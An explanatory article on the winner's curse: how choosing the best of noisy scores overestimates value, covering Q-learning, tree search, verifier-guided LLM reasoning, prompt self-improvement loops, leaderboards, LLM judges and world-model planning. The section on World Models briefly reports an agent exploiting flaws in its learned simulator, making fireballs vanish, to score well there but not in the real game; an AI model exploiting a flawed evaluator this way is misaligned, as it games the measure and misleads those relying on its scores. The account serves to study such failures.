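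Overestimation is sometimes useful during learning, because it leads the agent to explore actions it has tried too rarely. Lan and colleagues also ran the example with the eight rewards averaging +0.1, which made left the better choice. Ordinary Q-learning then found the best policy fastest, while double Q-learning, a common correction, settled on a worse one. With the average at −0.1, all the methods found the best policy, and double Q-learning was fastest.

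### One sample to choose, another to evaluate

Double Q-learning uses the double estimator, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010. The double estimator splits the measurements of every option into two independent halves. It picks the option with the highest estimate in the first half, then reports the second half's estimate for that option. The errors in the second half had no influence on the choice, so they still average to zero, and the reported value is an unbiased estimate of the chosen option's true value. Double Q-learning keeps two tables of values, picks the next action with one and takes that action's value from the other.

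Q-learning requires the value of the best option, however, and the chosen option may not be the best. The double estimator therefore underestimates the maximum on average, by exactly the regret of choosing with half the data. In the earlier example, there are 16 options and both standard deviations are 1. If each score is the average of two measurements, each with a noise variance of 2, an agent that chooses with one measurement and evaluates with the other gets an option worth 1.02 on average, and its estimate also averages 1.02. The best option is worth 1.77 on average, so the estimate is 0.75 too low. The agent also makes a worse choice than one that uses both measurements, which would get an option worth 1.25 on average.

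When all options are equally good, the double estimator is unbiased, because any option it picks is as good as the best. Its downward bias is largest when the options differ but the noise is large enough to hide which is best. In tree search or Q-learning, this bias passes to earlier steps just as an upward bias would.

Lan and colleagues try to tune the bias instead. Their method keeps several estimates of each action's value, takes the lowest for each action, and then takes the maximum of these across actions. Under their theory, which assumes equally good actions and uniformly distributed errors, with eight actions about four estimates per action bring the bias close to zero. Three leave it positive, and more than four make it increasingly negative.

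### Maximum, average or something between

Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, usually averages where one might expect a maximum. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, contrasts it with alpha-beta search, the classic method for chess, which backs up strict maxima and minima. Monte Carlo tree search grows its tree one node at a time. Each round starts at the root and repeatedly picks the child with the highest value of

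average result so far + c √( ln(visits to the parent) / visits to the child )

The second term favours children that the search has rarely visited, and c sets how strongly. When the search reaches a new node, it scores that node, often by playing the game out at random, and includes the result in the average of every node on the path.

Unlike the maximum, the average underestimates the parent's value, because it includes results from moves that the search tried and would not choose again. Suppose three moves are worth 1, 0 and 0. After 60, 20 and 20 visits, the parent's average is 0.6, although its true value is 1. After 900, 50 and 50 visits, it is 0.9. The average approaches the true value as the search concentrates on the best move, but this can be slow. Weighted backups are a compromise that weights each child according to how likely it is to be the best.

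*HAVER* (Nguyen, Barrett and Jun, 2025) compares such rules by mean squared error, which equals the squared bias plus the variance. Option i has N_i independent samples, and option 1 is the best of K options. The errors shrink as follows, ignoring constants in every row and logarithms in every row but the first.

| Rule | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Highest average | log(2K) / (smallest N_i) |
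| Average of the best option, if someone revealed which it was | 1 / N_1 |
| HAVER | at most 1 / N_1 |
| HAVER, with K* options tied for best and N samples of each | 1 / (K* N), once N is large enough |

The first row shows why taking the maximum works badly in a search. A good search visits bad moves only a few times, so a lucky result for one barely tested move can set the value of the whole node.

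HAVER, short for "head averaging", has three steps. It first finds the option with the highest lower confidence bound, which is its average minus a width that shrinks as the samples increase. It then collects every option whose average is at least that bound and whose width is at most one and a half times that of the option found in the first step. Finally, it averages the estimates for these options, weighting each by its number of samples. The first step guards against picking an option whose average is high because of a few lucky samples, and the averaging cancels noise among options too close to distinguish from the data.

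The theory requires very cautious widths. For 50 options with 500 samples each, the width is about 32 standard errors, so HAVER would average together all but the plainly inferior options. In the paper's tests, HAVER nevertheless had the lowest error in simulations of advertisements with different click rates. In Monte Carlo tree search on a grid game with 16 or 64 squares, it also earned more than taking the maximum or the average did, at every number of simulations tried. The grids were small and every move had a certain outcome, so the results are weak evidence about large searches.

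The best rule depends on how noisy the scores are. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of tree search with language models, recommends the maximum for writing code, where running tests is a nearly reliable check. It lists averages or sums for mathematics scored by a learned model, and the maximum of averages for agents acting in an environment. This fits the arithmetic above, since taking the maximum does little harm when the scores contain little noise.

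### Searching through a solution step by step

A language model can search through its own reasoning in the same way. In step-level beam search, the model writes K candidates for the next step, a verifier scores the partial solutions, and the search keeps the b with the highest scores. The model then writes K/b continuations of each, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete. This can eliminate wrong steps before the model completes the solutions that contain them.

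Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared this method with sampling complete solutions. They tested two language models with about 7 billion parameters, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. The verifier was either an outcome value model, which estimated the chance that a partial solution would lead to the right answer, or a process reward model, which judged whether the steps so far were correct. The search generated eight candidates per step for each path it kept, so it wrote more text than sampling did to produce the same number of complete solutions. This gave the search an advantage in the comparison.

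The measure was coverage, the share of problems for which at least one complete solution was right. With a single solution, search led plain sampling by more than 20 percentage points in some settings. By 32 solutions, plain sampling had overtaken search with both models, both verifiers and both problem sets. The next table shows search's lead over plain sampling for DeepSeekMath on MATH, in percentage points.

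| Difficulty | Outcome value model, 1 solution | Same, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Same, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues let the model finish each partial solution several times, and counted the partial solution as valid if any attempt reached the right answer. In searches guided by the outcome value model, 77% to 89% of failures occurred because the verifier ranked all the available valid partial solutions too low to be kept. Generating more candidates per step while keeping the same number of paths didn't help, and sometimes made coverage worse. Choosing which paths to keep partly at random, with better odds for higher scores, retained a valid path more often.

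These results show that search prunes good paths, but they don't measure overestimation directly, because coverage doesn't depend on the final scores or the final choice. Search can prune a valid path because the verifier overrated other paths or underrated that one. Solutions that share early steps also resemble one another, which lowers coverage compared with independent attempts even if the verifier makes no mistakes.

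Tree search has a much smaller disadvantage when measured by the accuracy of one final answer. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested a newer 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math, on 23 sets of mathematics problems in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*. Best-of-n with eight answers got 72.7% right, beam search 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. Those differences were not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated considerably more text. The verifier's scores correlated with correctness at about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier, so a search that prunes early relies on less reliable scores.

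*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) connected this pruning to the maximum over noisy scores. In its model, a step fails if every viable partial solution scores below some cutoff and enough hopeless ones score above it. One overrated candidate is enough if the search keeps a single path, but it takes eight if the search keeps eight, so wider beams reduce the risk without removing it. The risk also accumulates with depth, since the search can't recover a path it has dropped. If a search has a 5% chance of losing its last viable path at each step, it has only a 36% chance of still having one after 20 steps.

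Joo and Klabjan then added artificial noise to a verifier's scores on 100 problems. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduced the accuracy of ordinary beam search by a relative 12.7%, but reduced that of their variant by only 1.4%. The variant penalizes keeping paths that resemble each other, on the theory that a verifier that overrates one path will probably overrate similar ones. They report average gains of 17% to 35% over ordinary beam search, but those averages weight all problem sets equally, including two with only 30 problems each, where a few extra correct answers are a large relative gain. On the two larger sets, the change ranged from a loss of 0.2 percentage points to a gain of 4.4.

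*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026), by contrast, gives a theoretical result in favour of search. It studies a beam search that ranks partial answers by how likely the language model is to write them and uses a reward model only at the end. This approach has an advantage over best-of-n when answers are long. If the right next step has a probability of one half at each of 20 steps, a complete right answer turns up about once in a million samples, but a search needs only a few samples per step to find the right continuation. He and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed per step grows modestly with length for beam search, while the guarantees for best-of-n can worsen exponentially.

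Their proof assumes that, at every length, the beginning of the best answer is more probable than any other beginning. Under that assumption, a program that knew the exact probabilities could find the best answer by always taking the most probable next token. So the result shows that pruning works when the ranking is right and the program only has to estimate it from samples. It doesn't extend to a search whose verifier prefers the wrong paths. He and colleagues also show that without the assumption, a search keeping one path can lose the best answer at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it draws.

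### When looking further ahead makes decisions worse

In the 1980s, game researchers found a related problem in some artificial board games, where programs that searched more moves ahead chose worse moves. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, recount the explanation Nau and colleagues reached in 2010, that this "lookahead pathology" is strongest when each position has many possible moves, neighbouring positions differ greatly in value, and the scores are coarse.

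To see how these conditions work, suppose a program scores positions only as wins or losses and gets each one wrong 10% of the time, independently. Each player has three possible moves each turn. The program can judge the current position directly, or it can look two moves ahead, taking the minimum over the opponent's moves and then the maximum over its own.

If neighbouring positions differ as much as the rules allow, a won position has only one winning move, and each losing move gives the opponent only one winning reply. With three moves to choose from at each turn, looking two moves ahead then misjudges 23% of won positions and 22% of lost ones, more than twice the error of not searching. With five moves, the figures are 31% and 29%. If all nine positions two moves ahead have the same value, looking ahead with three moves per turn misjudges only 2% of won positions and 0.3% of lost ones.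 The search then combines nine independent estimates of the same value, so a few wrong ones seldom change the result.

Real games are mostly like the second case. A chess player who is a queen ahead is still ahead after most moves, and a program that scores positions on a fine scale can tell a large advantage from a doubtful one. In artificial games, similarity between neighbouring positions was enough to remove the pathology from minimax search. Deeper search was also a large part of why Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. In real games, researchers have found the pathology only in certain chess subgames and in variants of the board game Kalah.

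Nguyen and Ramanujan built games in which a single wrong move loses, and proved that more search can make Monte Carlo tree search choose worse moves in them, even if the program scores every position perfectly. This happens because the search averages results. Deep in the tree, the branches below a good move and a bad move contain nearly the same mix of wins and losses, so their averages converge. The proof requires an extreme amount of exploration, with the exploration constant c above 300 for only 100 rounds of search, when values near 1 are usual. In experiments, they found the pathology under a wider range of conditions.

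They also estimated that in 40% to 50% of the chess positions they sampled, more than nine in ten of the alternatives to the best move changed the winner. They decided the winner by the sign of a chess program's evaluation, so even a slight disadvantage counted as a loss. This makes the result weaker evidence that chess is prone to pathology.

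## Model selection: reusing the same test items

Developers often choose between models, prompts or agent designs by scoring each on the same test items and keeping the highest scorer. The items, such as questions with known answers or programming tasks with automatic checks, are only a sample of the work the system will later do, so the score is a noisy estimate of true accuracy. If a model's true accuracy is p, its score on n randomly drawn items has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that is right 70% of the time, the standard deviation is 11.5 percentage points with 16 items and 2.9 with 256. If ten such models had independent errors, the highest score would exceed 70% by about 17 points on average with 16 items, and by about 4 with 256.

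In practice all the models answer the same items, so they share part of their error, and shared errors cause less overestimation than independent ones. Only the items the models disagree on affect which model wins. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) adds that overestimation builds up while several models have similar scores. Once one model is far ahead, further items add almost no overestimation, because they are unlikely to change the leader.

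Many developers reuse the same test items through many rounds of changes. With new items each round, luck would affect each comparison differently. On a fixed set, a program that always gives the same answers always gets the same score, so a candidate that scored high by luck keeps that score, and later candidates have to beat it. According to *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023), the bias is likely to compound over a sequence of choices even if each choice adds very little.

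### Tuning past the point of improvement

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured how much harm a noisy selection score can do in machine learning, a problem they had pointed out in 2007. They studied hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how closely a classifier may follow its data. On 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 examples each, they adjusted these settings step by step to reduce the cross-validation error, which is measured on each part of the data in turn after training on the rest. This error kept falling, but the error on new data fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise.

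The same pattern appeared on real data in a comparison of two versions of a classifier, a simple one with a single scale setting for all inputs and a flexible one with a separate setting for each input. The flexible version can match the simple one by making all its settings equal, so with perfect tuning it would never do worse. On a data set called *heart*, the flexible version did better on the tuning criterion (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better) but got 22.8% of new cases wrong, against 16.7% for the simple version. The flexible version was significantly better on only one of 13 data sets.

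So tuning caused regret as well as overestimation. In the earlier example with normal errors, comparing more options never lowered the expected true value of the choice, but all of those options came from the same population. When a search adjusts settings step by step, later settings can be worse on average than earlier ones, and a later one can still win because of a lucky score.

Cawley and Talbot also argue that for choosing between settings, low noise matters at least as much as low bias. A score that is too high by the same amount for every setting still ranks them correctly, while an unbiased but noisy score may not. When they enlarged the validation set from 64 examples to 256, the chosen settings clustered more tightly around the best ones. To measure final performance fairly, they recommend repeating the whole selection from scratch for each new training split and testing the result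 on examples that played no role in it.

### A loop that keeps whatever scores better

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model receives its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and writes four new versions. The program scores each version on a selection set of n items. The best version replaces the current instruction, called the incumbent, if it scores higher. The loop runs for 20 rounds, usually with the same n items throughout.

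In their mathematical model, each rewrite has

measured gain = true gain + shared error + own error

The shared error comes from comparing all four rewrites with the same incumbent on the same items. If the incumbent was lucky on two items, every rewrite's measured gain is two items too low. This error doesn't change which rewrite ranks first, and it averages to zero on a fresh set. The general formula from the first section therefore gives the overestimation of the best rewrite, with only the rewrites' own errors counted as noise.

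Suppose the true gains and the total noise each have a standard deviation of 1, and half of the noise variance is shared across rewrites. The gain of the top-scoring rewrite out of four is then overestimated by 0.42 on average, compared with 0.73 if all the noise were independent. With 16 rewrites, the figures are 0.72 and 1.25. A shared half is realistic, since errors specific to each rewrite made up 44% to 60% of the noise variance in Hu and Tang's runs.

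The loop also accepts only rewrites with a positive measured change, which makes the overestimation worse when most rewrites do harm. Suppose the program tests one rewrite at a time, and every rewrite lowers accuracy by one standard deviation of the noise. The measured change is right on average across all rewrites, but the loop overestimates the accepted ones by 1.53 standard deviations on average, so they look like improvements of about half a standard deviation.

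Most rewrites did harm. In runs where Hu and Tang also scored every candidate on 600 held-out items, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the incumbent. To check the predicted size of the effect, they chose each round's best rewrite using some of the 600 items and measured its lead over the round's average on the rest. When they used 16 items to choose, the lead on the rest was only 1% to 51% of the lead on those 16. Across all settings and set sizes, the model's predictions of this percentage were off by an average of about 6 percentage points.

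### What the pre-registered runs found

Hu and Tang then fixed their design and five hypotheses in a dated plan before starting the main runs. They used two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and three tasks: TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K. They ran each combination of setting, rule and set size eight times. The examples of mistakes came from a separate pool, so a larger selection set improved the scoring without giving the model more information for its rewrites. They measured true accuracy on a new set of 600 held-out items.

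| Setting | Final score minus held-out accuracy: 16 items / 256 items | Held-out gain over the starting instruction: 16 items / 256 items |
|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion parameters | 17.3 / 1.4 | 13.7 / 24.2 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 16.6 / 1.3 | 14.0 / 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | 13.2 / 2.7 | −0.6 / −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 19.6 / 4.9 | 1.5 / 3.1 |

The loops' final scores were 13 to 20 percentage points too high when they selected on 16 items, but 1 to 5 points too high when they selected on 256. The reduction was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77 (p = 0.058).

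The larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC, but it did not detectably improve them on GSM8K. On Banking77, the loops with 16 items raised their selection score by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy stayed about the same. Earlier exploratory runs suggested that such loops would make the model worse on Banking77, but the pre-registered runs did not confirm this.

### Newer models and two prompt optimizers

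The overestimation might matter less for a newer model, or for a program designed to search over prompts. Hu and Tang tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from an already competent instruction. They also tested two existing prompt optimizers with the same model. GEPA rewrites a program's instruction after examining its failures, and returns the version that scores best on a validation set it reuses throughout. MIPROv2 writes a fixed list of instructions first, then searches among them. The table shows the average gain in percentage points on the selection or validation items and on held-out items.

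| System and task | 16 items: measured / held-out | 256 items: measured / held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Loop from a competent instruction, TREC | 14.8 / −1.5 | 6.0 / 4.6 |
| Same, Banking77 | 11.7 / 0.2 | 3.6 / 2.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 / 18.5 | 17.0 / 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 / 3.7 | 4.5 / 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 / 5.8 | 12.1 / 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 / −1.6 | 2.5 / 0.1 |

When GEPA scored programs on 16 items, its estimated gain on TREC was 26.5 points too high, but the program it returned was about as good as the one it found with 256 items. Both versions were limited to 2,250 evaluations. Scoring a program on 16 items uses fewer evaluations, so GEPA could collect 91 candidates instead of 9, and the wider search made up for the noisier choice. MIPROv2 had nearly the same list of instructions in both cases, so the larger set only made its choice more accurate, and its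 real gain on TREC doubled.

GEPA's overstatement with 16 items was also 1.1 to 1.9 times what the model predicted. The model treats the candidates as newly drawn, whereas GEPA builds later candidates from earlier ones that did well on the same validation items. None of this casts doubt on GEPA's published gains, because those were measured on separate test sets.

The evidence from the loops that started with a competent instruction is weaker than the evidence from the pre-registered runs, because Hu and Tang added four of the eight runs per setting after seeing the results of the first four. They describe the combined significance tests as exploratory.

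### An inflated incumbent as a hidden threshold

Overestimation need not change which option is selected in a single choice. But when new candidates are repeatedly compared with an incumbent, it can affect every later choice, because the error in a measured gain equals the candidate's error minus the incumbent's.

Suppose the current instruction has a true accuracy of 60% but scored 75% on 16 items. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 70% is better, but if its luck on those items is independent of the current instruction's, it beats 75% only about a quarter of the time. If the current instruction had scored 62.5%, close to its true accuracy, the rewrite would have won about two thirds of the time. A lucky score therefore makes an instruction harder to replace, a possible mechanism that Hu and Tang call lock-in.

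The threshold is lower if a rewrite keeps the incumbent's lucky answers. A small change of wording may do this by leaving most answers unchanged, and then both scores are too high by similar amounts. The threshold therefore can't be calculated from the incumbent's overestimation alone. In the pre-registered runs, that overestimation had grown by 13.6 points with 16 items and 1.7 points with 256 items by the second half of the run.

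In the first round, before any reuse, accepted changes overstated their gain by an average of 9.1 points with 16 items. The model predicted 9.0, although it was off by several points in individual settings. Changes accepted later, against an incumbent that had already won on the same items, overstated their gain by only 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 predicted by the model for fresh items. Lock-in would produce this pattern, because later candidates have to beat an incumbent whose score is already inflated.

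In the runs where every candidate also had a held-out score, the share of rewrites that beat the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in the second half. The share that beat it on held-out items fell only from 50% to 16%.

Hu and Tang could not establish whether lock-in prevents real improvements. Nearly all the late rewrites that looked better on held-out items were ahead by less than 1.8 points, which is within the error of a 600-item measurement. They also drew a new selection set every round in one setting, with three runs. The loop then accepted twice as many changes, but its final gain was lower, 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Three runs are too few to be conclusive, but if most rewrites do harm, a hidden threshold may help the loop more than it hinders it.

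### Stricter rules did not improve whole runs

If a loop accepts too many lucky changes, a stricter rule for accepting them should help. Hu and Tang tested three.

- A significance test required the best rewrite to beat the incumbent by more than chance would easily explain.
- Select-then-confirm chose the best rewrite on half of the items and required it to win on the other half too.
- A Bayes gate set its threshold from earlier runs on the same task.

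None of them beat the plain rule over whole runs. With 16 items, the Bayes gate ended an average of 2.1 points behind the plain rule and select-then-confirm 1.6 points behind, though either difference could be due to chance. The significance test fell much further behind on TREC, by 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger. On 16 items, a rewrite must win by at least five items, or 31 points, to pass this test at the usual 5% level. In eight TREC runs with the smaller model, the test accepted two changes, while the plain rule accepted 22.

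The same kinds of rule did help when Hu and Tang tested single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, the plain rule lowered accuracy by 0.47 points per decision, and the Bayes gate did 0.77 points better than the plain rule. The gate was hardly better at telling good changes from bad ones, since 59% of the changes it accepted were harmful, compared with 58% for the plain rule. It helped because it accepted a change in only 8% of decisions instead of 44%. On a reused set, the incumbent's inflated score may already block many changes, so a stricter rule may help less.

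### Sixty-four unused items

Estimating a loop's progress accurately is easier than improving the loop. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the late incumbent on items the loop had never used for selection. They compared this audit with two estimates that need no extra items: the gain measured on the selection set, and that gain after shrinking each accepted change according to its estimated reliability. The table shows results in percentage points for 151 runs with 16 selection items.

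| Estimate of the total gain | Average error | Typical size of the error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured on the selection set | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Same, after shrinkage | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit on 16 unused items | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit on 64 unused items | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit on 128 unused items | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The audit on 64 items takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number the loop uses to score candidates. It removes the average error because the loop did not use those items to choose an instruction. A developer who reran the loop until the audit looked good would lose that benefit. The audit is still imprecise, with a typical error about as large as the average true gain in these runs, which was 6.2 points. Measuring gains of a few points reliably would take a few hundred items.

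Shrinkage corrected the average but left errors of up to 8.5 points in individual settings. It relies on differences between candidates in the same round, so it cannot detect an error they all share. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives corrected confidence intervals for searches that reuse test items.

### A bound for agent harnesses

Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, applied a similar loop to agent harnesses. A harness is the code and text around a fixed model, including its prompts, tools and checks. A language model proposed two edits per round, and the program scored each one on 48 travel-planning tasks. To judge how far the best score might be too high, they used the bound

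average overestimation ≤ s √(2 ln K)

where K is the number of candidates and s measures the noise in one score (its standard deviation, if the noise is normal). The winner's error can't be larger than the largest error among all K candidates, and the right-hand side limits the average of that largest error. The bound requires the noise to have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, but the candidates may differ in quality and their errors may be correlated.

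Scores from one run through the 48 tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.023. With 10 to about 30 candidates, the bound on overestimation is 0.05 to 0.06. Averaging four runs halves the noise and lowers the bound to 0.025 to 0.030, below the 0.035 that Tian and colleagues treat as the smallest difference they can detect. If the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, the actual overestimation would be about a quarter lower than the bound.

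The bound covers only the noise between repeated runs on the same tasks. More runs can't show whether those 48 tasks happen to suit the chosen harness, so Tian and colleagues held out 72 other tasks to check this. The final harness raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 0.16 to 0.30 on the held-out tasks, nearly the same gain as on the 48 tasks used for selection.

They also report that in an early series of rounds, one lucky score set the standard too high, and the loop then rejected eight candidates in a row. Afterwards they reran each accepted harness and used the new score as the standard. In three rounds with the 4-billion-parameter model, the winning scores of 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 fell to 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 on the rerun. Two of these drops exceed 0.030, which is possible because the bound limits an average, not each case. In a series with a larger model, the changes were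 smaller, and one score went up.

### Public leaderboards

A public leaderboard selects a winner from many developers' entries. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (*SOTA or Luck?*, 2026) estimated how much this inflates the top score. They repeatedly drew random samples of the benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. The samples were smaller than the full set because the usual method, which draws samples as large as the full set, can fail when models are nearly tied. They then scaled the result to the full number of tasks.

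SWE-bench Verified tests models on 500 software engineering tasks. Two of its 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2%, and the method estimates that this score is 0.9 points too high. Xu and colleagues could not confidently distinguish the top 13 entries from one another. If errors were independent, 13 equally good models would produce an overestimate of about 3 points. The estimated 0.9 points is much smaller, but it still exceeds seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025.

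Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. As a check, the models were ranked on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

The correction covers only the entries on the list, so it can't account for candidates that a developer tested but never published. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta had 27 private versions there shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025.

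Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model to measure the effect of luck alone. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of about ±20 points. If those margins are 95% intervals, a company that entered 27 identical copies and published the best would gain about 22 points from luck.

Real versions also differ in quality, so private testing partly helps a company find its best model. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much of the gain in score comes from luck and how much from quality, and the paper's own simulations don't settle the size of the total gain. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and another gives about 50 from 20. Several of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

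### Judges with the same tastes

Some leaderboards use language models as judges and average their scores. More judges reduce the noise, but the judges may share a taste for a particular model's style. Arbuzov calculates the effect for N equally good models and k judges:

overestimation of the winner = m_N √( t² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k] + e²/k )

Here t is the standard deviation of a judge's tastes for particular models, ρ is the correlation between different judges' tastes, and e is the standard deviation of the noise in a single judgment. As k grows, every term under the root except t²ρ shrinks towards zero, so the overestimation can't fall below m_N × t × √ρ, however many judges there are.

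With 20 models, t = 0.5 and e = 1, one judge overestimates the winner by 2.09 in log-odds, Arbuzov's scale for quality. Ten judges with unrelated tastes reduce the overestimate to 0.66. If their tastes have a correlation of 0.9, ten judges reduce it only to 1.07, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.89.

If a judge overrates every model by the same amount, the winner doesn't change. But a judge that favors one model can make it win, and averaging across judges doesn't remove that bias if they all share it.

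These numbers depend on assumed values of t, e and ρ, which Arbuzov has not measured on a real panel. Under those assumptions, ten judges with a correlation of 0.5 do as well as a hundred with a correlation of 0.9. Adding judges from a different model family helps only if their tastes differ from the others' and are not much stronger.

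## Agent planning: plans that lead to where the model is wrong

A planning agent uses a world model, a program that predicts what will follow from an action, to search for the sequence of actions with the best predicted outcome. It rarely has a fixed list of options. With four possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are about a trillion plans. The search scores only a few of them and keeps moving towards those with higher predicted values.

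A plan's predicted value is its true value plus the model's error. A search that improves a plan in small steps therefore follows

slope of predicted value = slope of true value + slope of error

*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses this equation to explain why planning can go wrong. The second term steers the search towards plans that the model overrates. Near a good plan the first term is small, so further search mostly follows the error. The largest errors tend to occur in plans unlike anything in the training data, because training corrects errors only where there are data.

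Averaging repeated evaluations doesn't remove this kind of error, because a world model makes the same mistake every time it evaluates the same plan. If its predictions are partly random, averaging reduces only the random part. Averaging helps more when the errors are independent. In the example with 16 options and both standard deviations at 1, averaging four independent scores per option would cut the overestimation from 1.25 to 0.39.

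### The game in which monsters stopped shooting

In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network on 10,000 games played with random moves to imitate a scene from the video game Doom, in which the player dodges fireballs. They then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation and tested it in the real game. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. A "temperature" setting controls how random the imitation is.

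| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the model never fired, so the agent learned nothing about dodging. In the real game it scored slightly worse than random moves, which scored 210. In other early runs, the agent learned to move in ways that made fireballs disappear as they formed. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made such tricks unreliable and closed the gap between scores in the model and in the real game, but too much randomness made the task hard to learn.

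*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, which plans with several networks instead of one. The networks tend to disagree where data are scarce, so averaging their predictions lowers the score of a plan that exploits a flaw in one of them. On a simulated running robot, PETS matched two standard methods that use no world model, with 8 and 125 times fewer samples. MOPO, a 2020 method, went further by subtracting a penalty for the model's uncertainty from each predicted reward, which is a kind of margin. Both methods need the networks to disagree where they are wrong, but networks that share a mistake may agree.

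### A model that passes every check

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example where a model looks reliable by the usual standards, but the choice it rates best is worthless. In the example, someone must choose a dose between 0 and 1.

1. The true outcome rises in a straight line from 0 at dose 0 to 1 at dose 0.99, then drops back to 0 at dose 1.
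2. A past experiment assigned doses uniformly at random and recorded the outcomes without noise, in unlimited quantity.
3. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin. Its least-squares slope is the average of dose × outcome divided by the average of dose², which is (1 + 0.99)/2, or 0.995.
4. The line rises all the way, so the optimizer picks dose 1 and promises an outcome of 0.995.
5. The actual outcome at dose 1 is 0.

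The random doses gave an average outcome of 0.5. The analyst predicts nearly double that, but the actual outcome is 0. For a peak of height y at dose t₀, the predicted outcome is y(1 + t₀)/2 and the actual outcome is always 0.

The model is accurate, since the line explains 96% of the variance in outcomes at new random doses. It is stable, because any other sample would give the same line. It also looks calibrated, because if the analyst sorts the predictions into ten equal groups, the average prediction is within 0.04 of the average outcome in every group. The analyst would see the problem only by separately checking the top 1% of doses, where the average prediction is 0.99 and the average outcome is 0.5.

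Randomizing the doses rules out hidden differences between people who got high and low doses, but it doesn't make the outcome linear in dose. Splitting the sample doesn't help either. If the analyst chooses the dose with one half of the data and evaluates it with a line fitted to the other half, much as the double estimator does, the predicted value is still 0.995 because both halves give the same line. Splitting corrects for sampling noise, which plays no part here. The lines in an ensemble would also be identical, so a penalty for disagreement would be zero.

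The assumption of correct specification fails because a straight line cannot represent an outcome that rises and then falls. A single real trial at dose 1 would have revealed the error.

The same problem can occur even when the model can represent the truth, as in a second case built by Bastani and colleagues. Refugees go to town A or town B. Each refugee has a characteristic x, which averages zero, and an expected outcome of b × x in either town, so no assignment can improve the average. The model has one term for x and another for x in town B. Because nearly all past refugees went to B, these terms are almost always equal in the data. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, splits b evenly between them. The model then correctly predicts b × x in B but wrongly predicts half of that in A.

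For anyone with a negative x, moving to A now appears to halve the shortfall. The predicted average gain from assigning people this way is about 0.2b, but the actual gain is zero. All four common justifications hold: the model is accurate and stable, assignment was random, the model is correctly specified, and the samples are split. But they also rely on an unstated assumption, that predictions are unbiased for the assignments the optimizer chooses, and it fails here. The penalty creates the same bias in every sample. More data would remove the bias if a fixed share of people went to A, but the proof allows that share to shrink as the data set grows.

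### Refugee placement, simulated and real

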